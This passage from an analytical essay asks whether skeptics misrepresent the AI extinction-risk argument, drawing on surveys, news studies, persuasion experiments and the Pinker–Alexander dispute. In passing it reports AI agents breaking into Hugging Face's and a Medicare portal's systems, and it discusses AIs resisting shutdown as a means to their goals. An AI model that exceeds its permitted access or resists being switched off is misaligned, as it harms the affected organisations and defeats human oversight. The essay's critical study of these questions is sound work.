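So more than a third of the respondents accepted the premise of a popular rebuttal. But believing that people can always turn AI off doesn't misrepresent anyone's argument. It's also unclear which AIs the statement refers to, and a respondent who had today's systems in mind could reasonably agree with it.

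The statement about drives misstates the AI risk argument, in which self-preservation is a means to other goals and doesn't emerge spontaneously. A respondent could accept the argument and still reject the statement, which may be why safety researchers' answers differed so little from everyone else's. Field supports work on AI safety and wrote the survey during an AI safety fellowship, so the misstatement came from a proponent.

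Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says that just 21% "had heard of" it, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. The remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. Quoting the abstract therefore makes AI researchers sound more ignorant than they are. A researcher could also know the idea without knowing its name, for example from Russell's story about the coffee robot.

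People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools (29% against 41%).

Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research instead of disagreement with it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak for several reasons:

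- The groups are small. About 23% of respondents knew scalable oversight well, which is roughly 26 people, so the 15% who agreed about turning AI off amounts to about four.
- Safety researchers know these terms because of their job, and they probably chose the job because they were worried. Concern may lead to familiarity instead of the other way around.
- The relationship is loose. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other.
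- Nine in ten people who received the survey didn't answer it, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Field suggests that cartoonish public versions of the argument, such as *The Terminator*, may help explain why experts know so little about the technical work. The survey didn't measure where respondents had learned about AI risk, but it included a question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One person named the idea that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another thought the pressing problem was "evil corporations" rather than "evil AI destroying humanity". A third named the belief that people can turn off a badly behaved AI. Some experts evidently associate the subject with films and evil machines, but a few selected comments can't show how many.

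### What studies of the news measure

Most readers learn about AI from the press, not from researchers. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles appeared in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Software labeled the roles of words in about 49,000 sentences about AI, such as who was warning whom about what.

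The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the launch. Two coders then read 400 sentences containing such language. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase involved specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about a broad or unspecified threat also roughly doubled, to 28% by one coder's judgment and 30.5% by the other's.

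A vague warning leaves out the reason for the danger, as the Axios article after Coxon's resignation did, but it isn't a straw man. Most news about AI in that period probably didn't discuss the AI risk argument at all, since only about 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, both before and after the launch.

Ryazanov and colleagues also looked for language that treats AI as a thinker or speaker. It fell slightly, from 3.2% of sentences about AI to 2.3%. Before the launch, more than a fifth of the examples came from a single trend of articles about what "AI thinks" celebrities will look like when they are old. Researchers who rely on automated counts of such language could therefore mistake celebrity gossip for a belief in machine minds.

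Two larger studies examined which risks the press reports. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4o to summarize the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and sort them into seven categories. One category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20% of the American articles. It includes both chatbots whose safeguards break easily and AI that wipes out humanity. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about weak safeguards and right-leaning outlets more about extinction, so two readers could see equal amounts of "AI safety" coverage and learn about very different dangers.

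*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of news coverage in 27 countries by the same researchers, separated harms into six categories. Existential risks ranked fifth in coverage, ahead of only environmental ones. This doesn't fit the complaint that stories about extinction crowd out everything else, at least for coverage up to October 2024. Coverage may have changed a great deal since then, particularly after Coxon's resignation.

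*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. It identified three recurring debates: whether AI is designed from the top down or emerges from training, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down. The second resembles a split Field found among researchers, some of whom see AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. A choice between tool and mind leaves out the kind of system many proponents of the AI risk argument describe, which pursues goals but is unlike a human mind.

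None of these studies can show how often the press misrepresents the argument, because they examine only the articles, and a coder must also know what the person under attack really said to recognize a straw man. Short extracts, such as Yudkowsky's "wants us dead", are especially unreliable. Ryazanov and colleagues analyzed only sentences that mentioned AI explicitly, so they could have missed an explanation in the next sentence that referred to AI as "it".

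### Does explaining the argument change minds?

Yampolskiy recommends education as a remedy for skepticism and writes that a "sharp mind" would find it difficult to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Thorstad and LeCun are counterexamples, since both know the argument and remain unconvinced.

Field tested whether a short reading would change researchers' views. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly chosen texts, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

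- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarizes the problem of misaligned AI;
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison.

Readers liked Russell's text best. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and the four texts produced similar reactions. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people got past the reading to the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Field also didn't choose the texts to correct any particular misunderstanding. One reader of a text that extrapolated from past progress complained about its forecasting, a reason for skepticism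 unrelated to straw men.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect on its audience. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human text. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

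The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
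| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their minds because they heard the argument's reasons for the first time, but the survey didn't ask what they had previously believed about those reasons. They may also have been deferring to a confident speaker, or giving the answer they thought the organizers wanted. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of around 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

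The Harvard data also complicate Field's explanation. Before the talk, people who knew the argument well gave roughly the same risk estimates as people who knew little about it, perhaps because even the newcomers were interested enough to attend.

Popularizers might worry that human-like words such as "want" and "think" mislead the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 American adults in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of them read one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether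 it will replace workers and similar issues.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. But the texts were neutral explanations, so the result may not apply to a phrase like "summoning the demon". Wording could also have an effect over years that wouldn't show up in a single session.

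Another 97 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was inconclusive. One statement in that part of the survey was that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, so a reader could become more pessimistic about AI in general without changing a view that is central to the AI risk argument. This group had no comparison text, and the questions about control differed before and after the reading, which makes a small change hard to detect.

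An older experiment tested the straw man itself, though on a subject other than AI. *The Persuasiveness of the Straw Man Rhetorical Technique* (Bizer, Kozak and Holterman, 2009) found that a straw man persuaded people mainly when they had little motivation to think carefully about the issue. Someone skimming a column on AI fits that description better than a researcher or someone attending an evening lecture. If the finding holds for AI risk, the people most affected by straw men are the least likely to read a long correction.

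### A study that would count straw men

Researchers could find out how common straw men are by applying the three-question test to a proper sample. The study might work like this:

1. **Collect the articles.** Researchers would search newspapers, magazines, blogs and interview transcripts for discussions of whether AI could permanently disempower or kill humanity, and draw a random sample. They shouldn't start from proponents' complaints about critics, or the other way around. Screening would take a lot of work. If only 2% of articles about AI are relevant, finding 400 would mean checking about 20,000.
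2. **Mark the passages.** Coders would mark every passage in which a writer describes or answers someone else's view. The sample should include critics rebutting proponents, proponents rebutting critics, and popularizers explaining the argument. Coders would read the whole article, since a writer may state the argument fairly on one page and distort it on the next, as Shermer did.
3. **Check the source.** For each passage, coders would record whether the writer names anyone. They would then receive a file of what that person had said by the date of the article and decide whether it contains the claim. If the writer names nobody, a researcher would search for someone who held the view.
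4. **Check the argument.** Coders would decide whether any of the five steps fails if the claim is false. Passages that answer only one person's careless remark, and say so, would count as fair.
5. **Compare the coders.** Someone who accepts the AI risk argument and someone who rejects it would independently code every passage, without seeing the writer's name where possible. They would publish their disagreements along with the results.

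The last step matters because people with different backgrounds read the same words differently. When Ryazanov and colleagues asked a computer scientist and a social scientist to classify human-like language about AI, the two agreed on only 60% to 65% of the sentences. Deciding whether a paraphrase is fair will probably be harder than that classification.

Even a higher rate of agreement could be mostly due to chance. Suppose two coders each label 20% of passages as straw men. If they chose the passages at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), mostly ones that neither had labeled. An agreement rate of 70% would therefore be barely better than chance. The researchers would need to practice on a separate set of passages until their agreement was well above chance, and to report how far above it was.

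In a sample of 400 passages from critics, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a common distortion from a rare one. The researchers should also report results weighted by readership, because one straw man in a national newspaper may reach more people than a hundred on small blogs.

A second part of the study would test corrections. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a column containing a straw man, the same column followed by a short correction, a column that rebuts the argument accurately, or an article on another subject. With 400 people in each group, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. With 22 in each, as in Field's experiment, the difference would have to be more than four times as large for them to have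 the same chance of detecting it.

The researchers should measure understanding separately from concern, and measure both again a few weeks later. They could ask participants to explain why a system without hatred or ambition might resist being switched off. A participant who can explain this and still thinks catastrophe is unlikely has understood the argument and rejected it, so the correction has worked.

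## Which skeptical arguments are not straw men?

Steven Pinker has at some times distorted the AI risk argument and at others rejected it without distorting it. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, Alexander replied with his own letter, and Pinker followed with a much longer essay in November. Each man quotes the other, so readers can compare each reply with the words it answers.

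### What Pinker and Alexander accuse each other of

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that formal debates reward zingers and reduce a complex question to two sides. He apologized for any offense and praised Alexander's integrity, but maintained that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips.

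Proponents did invent the paperclip machine, so Pinker isn't attacking a hollow man. But Bostrom used it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, and none of the argument's five steps depends on anyone building such a machine. Pinker's remark is therefore a weak man when treated as an answer to the whole argument.

Pinker (2026) picked a better target two months later in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander and his co-authors published the scenario as a forecast, so it is fair to ask him to defend it. Pinker also keeps the words that give the AI's motive, which Wennerberg had cut from the same passage.

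Pinker is less careful with the date. He says that Alexander has named no year for human extinction, then adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of human-level general AI, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Someone skimming his opening could think that Alexander expected humanity to die almost immediately, so this is a small straw man, though probably an accidental one.

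Alexander's complaints about Pinker are partly fair. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that he attacks ideas, not people. His 2015 essay did blame "alpha-male psychology" for AI dystopias, although "only" is Alexander's addition. In 2023 Pinker also complained of a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" that people worried about AI share with parts of the effective altruism movement (Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). It is fair to criticize a habit of reasoning, but membership in a movement has no bearing on whether the reasoning is sound.

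Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, is far more personal. He calls Pinker's writing on the subject dishonorable and says he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. But he at least answers Pinker's arguments first and keeps the insults separate.

Alexander and Pinker may agree more than their tone suggests. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, has Rand point out that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation. In her view, they disagree about the nature of the machine. She asks Alexander, who fears a machine smarter than people, what it would be smarter at.

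### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The first argument in Pinker's letter raises the same question. He says that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull people to smart people to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

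Pinker's phrase "perfect omniscience" fails as a rebuttal because superintelligence, as Bostrom and MIRI use the word, falls well short of knowing everything. But Pinker has noticed that some proponents habitually answer every practical obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it. A system that could get around any obstacle would effectively be omniscient.

The rest of Pinker's argument doesn't depend on that exaggeration. It bears directly on the first step, that developers may build systems more capable than people, because this step has no clear meaning if "more capable" has none.

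Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will become more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability.

Alexander defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarize as a general factor called *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

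This evidence weakens Pinker's argument less than Alexander supposes. Later models have generally had more data and computing power than earlier ones, which would improve many separate skills even if no single ability connected them. Correlations also allow for many exceptions. If two skills have a correlation of 0.7, differences in one account for only about half of the variation in the other (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

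Alexander's argument doesn't really need *g*, though. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that are good at planning and at tasks that confer power. A system could write bad poetry, fail at puzzles that children find easy, and still be better than any person at hacking and making money. To defeat the first step, a critic would have to name a skill necessary for gaining power and explain why AI will not acquire it.

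*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* proposes that AI abilities don't lie along a single line, which should make both sides more cautious. If so, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at obvious tasks, and those failures alone don't show that a system lacks great general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score doesn't show that a system is good at much else.

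Pinker's side relied heavily on such failures in a 2022 email debate about whether larger language models would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were mostly struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were struck by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 could not count two trophies plus one more, but GPT-4 could. Alexander notes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

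Alexander, however, overstates how wrong Pinker was. He writes that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent, but the 2023 remark he quotes, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", allows for a great deal of improvement. Alexander had no need to exaggerate Pinker's doubt, which has held up poorly as worded because the length of the software tasks that AI can finish has since grown exponentially.

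### How far can thinking go without experiments?

A proof about fluids doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, because mathematicians can prove things without a laboratory. A system designing a drug has to learn how real bodies react to it, and cells don't grow any faster for a superintelligence than for human researchers.

Greater intelligence also brings diminishing returns on some problems. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. Hanania argued for diminishing returns of this kind in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence* and published the email discussion with Pinker that followed.

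The best reply to this objection is that power depends on being ahead of rivals, and a small lead can be enough. A trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can become very rich without knowing what the market will do next year. The objection therefore works best against scenarios in which an AI invents wholly new weapons within days, and is weak against those in which it uses existing technology over a longer period.

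Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, used jokes to make the point about limits in a 2016 talk, which he published that year on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. He set out the argument's premises before objecting to them, which most popular critics don't do. The talk is the source of "Einstein's Cat" and "Slavic Pessimism", two of the objections that Yampolskiy considered too weak to describe.

Two skeptical arguments are reasonable warnings against confusing intelligence with power, a confusion Toby Walsh also found in the story of the paperclip factories. One is that even Einstein could not put an unwilling cat into a carrier by being clever. The other is that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. But people do get cats to the vet, with food, towels and sedatives if necessary, and Australian farmers later killed tens of thousands of emus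 for a bounty. In both cases, people could try other methods after the first one failed, and they eventually succeeded.

"Slavic Pessimism" is the claim that people can't build anything properly, not even a secure webcam, and so have no hope of programming a perfect morality into a machine. Cegłowski uses it to question the whole project of AI safety, but a proponent of the AI risk argument could use the same claim to defend its third step.

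MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) begins by restating the talk's argument, then addresses the objections one at a time.

### Will AI spread slowly enough to manage?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world greatly, but over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organizations have to rearrange their work to benefit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them.

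Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives people time to find and correct mistakes, particularly in fields such as medicine, where regulators and users are slow to trust new tools. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power. A company can give a very capable system few permissions, watch what it does and keep the important decisions for people.

This does not distort the AI risk argument. It is a reason to doubt the fifth step, and observers can check its predictions, such as how long hospitals and banks will take to hand over decisions.

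The objection is also easy to stretch too far, because a claim about speed can pass for a claim about direction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" common among people who work on AI safety, and observes that each of its three claims combines the two:

| Where AI is heading | How fast, or how far |
|---|---|
| AI will do most of the work of building better AI | Within a few years, with a dramatic speed-up in progress |
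| AI will become far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task | Soon after AI takes over that work |
| Superintelligence will transform the world | Very shortly after it arrives, perhaps with a century of progress in a decade |

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against the second column. The five steps set no date, so they depend mostly on the first column. But speed matters to the fifth step, because a slow change gives people more chances to notice a problem and switch something off. A critic who shows that AI spreads slowly has given a reason to think catastrophe is less likely, but hasn't ruled it out.

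Proponents have two good replies. First, AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt a new model. They can use it in their own laboratories on the day they finish it, and the feedback in the first row of the table would begin there. Second, an AI can affect organizations that never adopted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the break-in did not depend on Hugging Face buying anything from OpenAI. Skeptics dispute how much such incidents prove. Jerry Kaplan, who rejects the doomers' case, discussed what the incidents did and didn't show in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

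A slow spread doesn't guarantee control either, since people can gradually become too dependent on a system to turn it off. According to Robbins, Pinker treats AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander answers that people will hand the power over. This is much the same disagreement as over the checkpoints argument.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk* with several *AI 2027* authors. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, meaning AI that is highly capable across the board, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. Their dispute is therefore largely about whether and when such systems will exist. Their ability to write the article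 together suggests that neither side had been attacking a straw man.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He notes that this is higher than a prediction market's estimate of Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins reports that Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points" later in the essay. The question of where the estimates come from also came up in Pinker's interview with Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

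Pinker is not attacking a straw man here, because proponents do publish such numbers. The comparison with Rubio also shows that these numbers lack the checks of a prediction market, since nobody could collect on a correct forecast of extinction. Traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, and everyone will know the answer by a certain date.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the problem in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability:

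- **From past cases.** An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many similar houses have burned. For AI, the answer depends on which cases count as similar. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low figure. Many species have died out after meeting a more capable one, which suggests a high one.
- **From a theory.** Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski opens his talk with this case. Two nitrogen atoms can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts, so the question was whether the reaction would keep itself going. Physicists could compare the energy it would produce with the energy the fireball would lose. There are no such equations for a system's future goals.
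- **From judgment.** A forecaster can simply say how likely something seems. These figures have some value if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record on human extinction.

Surveys of experts support the worry about judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but an estimate that can double when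 the question gets narrower is not precise.

Discussion doesn't seem to settle the matter. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and barely moved toward each other.

Events won't settle it soon either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of human extinction by 2040, another gives 1%, and you think each is equally likely to be the better forecaster. If humanity survives to 2040, an outcome the first gave an 80% chance and the second 99%, your confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 45% (0.80 ÷ 1.79). Survival would be only weak evidence against the 20% forecast, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

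The objection that the evidence can't support a probability of doom is a strong one against anyone who presents such a number as a finding. But it applies equally to low numbers. If the evidence can't support 20%, it can't support 0.1% either, and a critic who calls the scenarios preposterous is in effect giving a very low probability. Pinker can't say both that nobody knows and that catastrophe is very unlikely without giving separate reasons for the second claim.

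In 2023 he did offer such a reason, in a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes. He says that proponents start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". Carlsmith's own arithmetic supports this criticism of the argument's structure, but a critic still has to say which steps are dubious and how dubious they are.

People often have to act on rough guesses, which may be good enough. Requiring developers to keep a working off switch would make sense whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because it costs relatively little. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI is much harder to justify at 1%. That the numbers are unreliable is therefore a better objection to drastic policies than to cheap precautions.

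### Who benefits from the warning?

Attacks on motive avoid the argument instead of distorting it. The science writer Philip Ball blamed the AI industry for imposing the story of AI doom on everyone else. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Using either claim to reject the five steps would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

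The dates are also a problem for Ball's version, because Wiener and Good published their warnings in the 1960s, when there were no AI companies to impose anything.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists several motives that critics have suggested for AI companies to promote concern about AI risk. Companies might be advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also seem capable of handling a customer's paperwork. They might be drawing attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or they might want regulation that only a few large, well-connected firms could survive, which he considers the most popular theory. He thinks all three are "clearly false".

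Alexander's best evidence is about timing. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a discussion of strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he talked about getting competing organizations to cooperate on safety. He can't have invented a worry in 2013 to sell a product that did not exist. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he left Anthropic.

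Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues to show that outsiders worry too. It covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. By his account, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. This is good evidence against the idea that concern exists only inside companies. The figures deserve some caution because they vary with the wording, and they are compatible with most researchers thinking that extinction is unlikely.

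Alexander's stronger claim, that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies, requires a comparison between the two groups. Field's much smaller survey includes one. Its industry respondents were slightly more inclined than its academics to call the risks overstated, which fits Alexander's view, but fewer than 20 respondents were from industry. The individuals Alexander cites are weaker evidence, since anyone can pick examples. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although he says two sentences earlier that Hinton had quit a job at Google.

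Sincerity also doesn't exclude self-interest. Amodei could have believed since 2013 that the danger was real, and Anthropic's sales staff could still find the warnings useful. Alexander disproves the claim that companies made the story up, but not the claim that some company has exploited it.

People who warn about AI also question their opponents' motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social media users who accused those warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing or globalist causes, or of helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power. He responds that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these accusations for their own reasons, though he admits that well-funded groups are also trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public. Both sides' claims about each other's motives and funding could be true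 without showing whether AI is dangerous.

Motive matters when someone asks to be believed because of who they are. Coverage of Coxon relied heavily on the fact that he had worked at two leading AI companies, so it was reasonable to ask what he had seen there and whether he had anything to gain. Marcus (2026) handled this well in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He disagreed with Coxon's forecast that humanity might be gone in five years, but defended him against false claims about his career and an unsupported one about his politics. He also separated what Coxon could know, such as what people at the companies were thinking, from what lay outside Coxon's expertise. He told readers not to worry about "that particular scenario", which is a narrower claim than saying that AI could never threaten humanity.

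### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Marcus also thinks that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Swoboda and colleagues name the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Facebook executive Nick Clegg among the critics who have said something like this, which is known as the distraction argument. It goes at least as far back as 2017, when MIRI answered Cegłowski's version.

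The argument that concern about AI risk distracts from other problems isn't a straw man, because it doesn't misdescribe what proponents believe. It is about priorities and doesn't show that proponents are wrong, since a danger can be real even if attention to it distracts from another. It becomes a poor rebuttal only when a critic uses it to conclude that the danger does not exist.

As a claim about priorities, the distraction argument needs evidence that attention to extinction takes attention away from other things. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for this effect in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then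 measured how worried people were about different dangers.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments had enough participants that they should have detected any distraction effect large enough to matter in practice, at least among ordinary readers shortly after they saw the headlines.

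The experiments don't rule out other kinds of distraction. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a newspaper has one front page, a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget. The counts by Allaham and colleagues showed little sign of one concern crowding out another in newspapers. Researchers could look for this effect in legislatures by comparing the hearings and bills devoted to each kind of harm before and after a surge of warnings, such as the one that followed Coxon's resignation.

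Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a version of the distraction argument that no survey of readers could test, because the people he considers distracted are the engineers. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, he argued that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the labs' fixation on a "coming machine god" is making it worse. If a company's safety staff spend their time on hypothetical superintelligence and neglect ordinary access controls, Korman is right to complain, even if all five steps of the AI risk argument are true.

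But much of the work serves both purposes. A test environment that an agent can't leave protects Medicare today, and it is also one of the first things that anyone worried about a more capable system would want. Korman's case would be stronger with evidence of a trade-off inside a particular lab, such as a team that postponed routine security work to study superintelligence.
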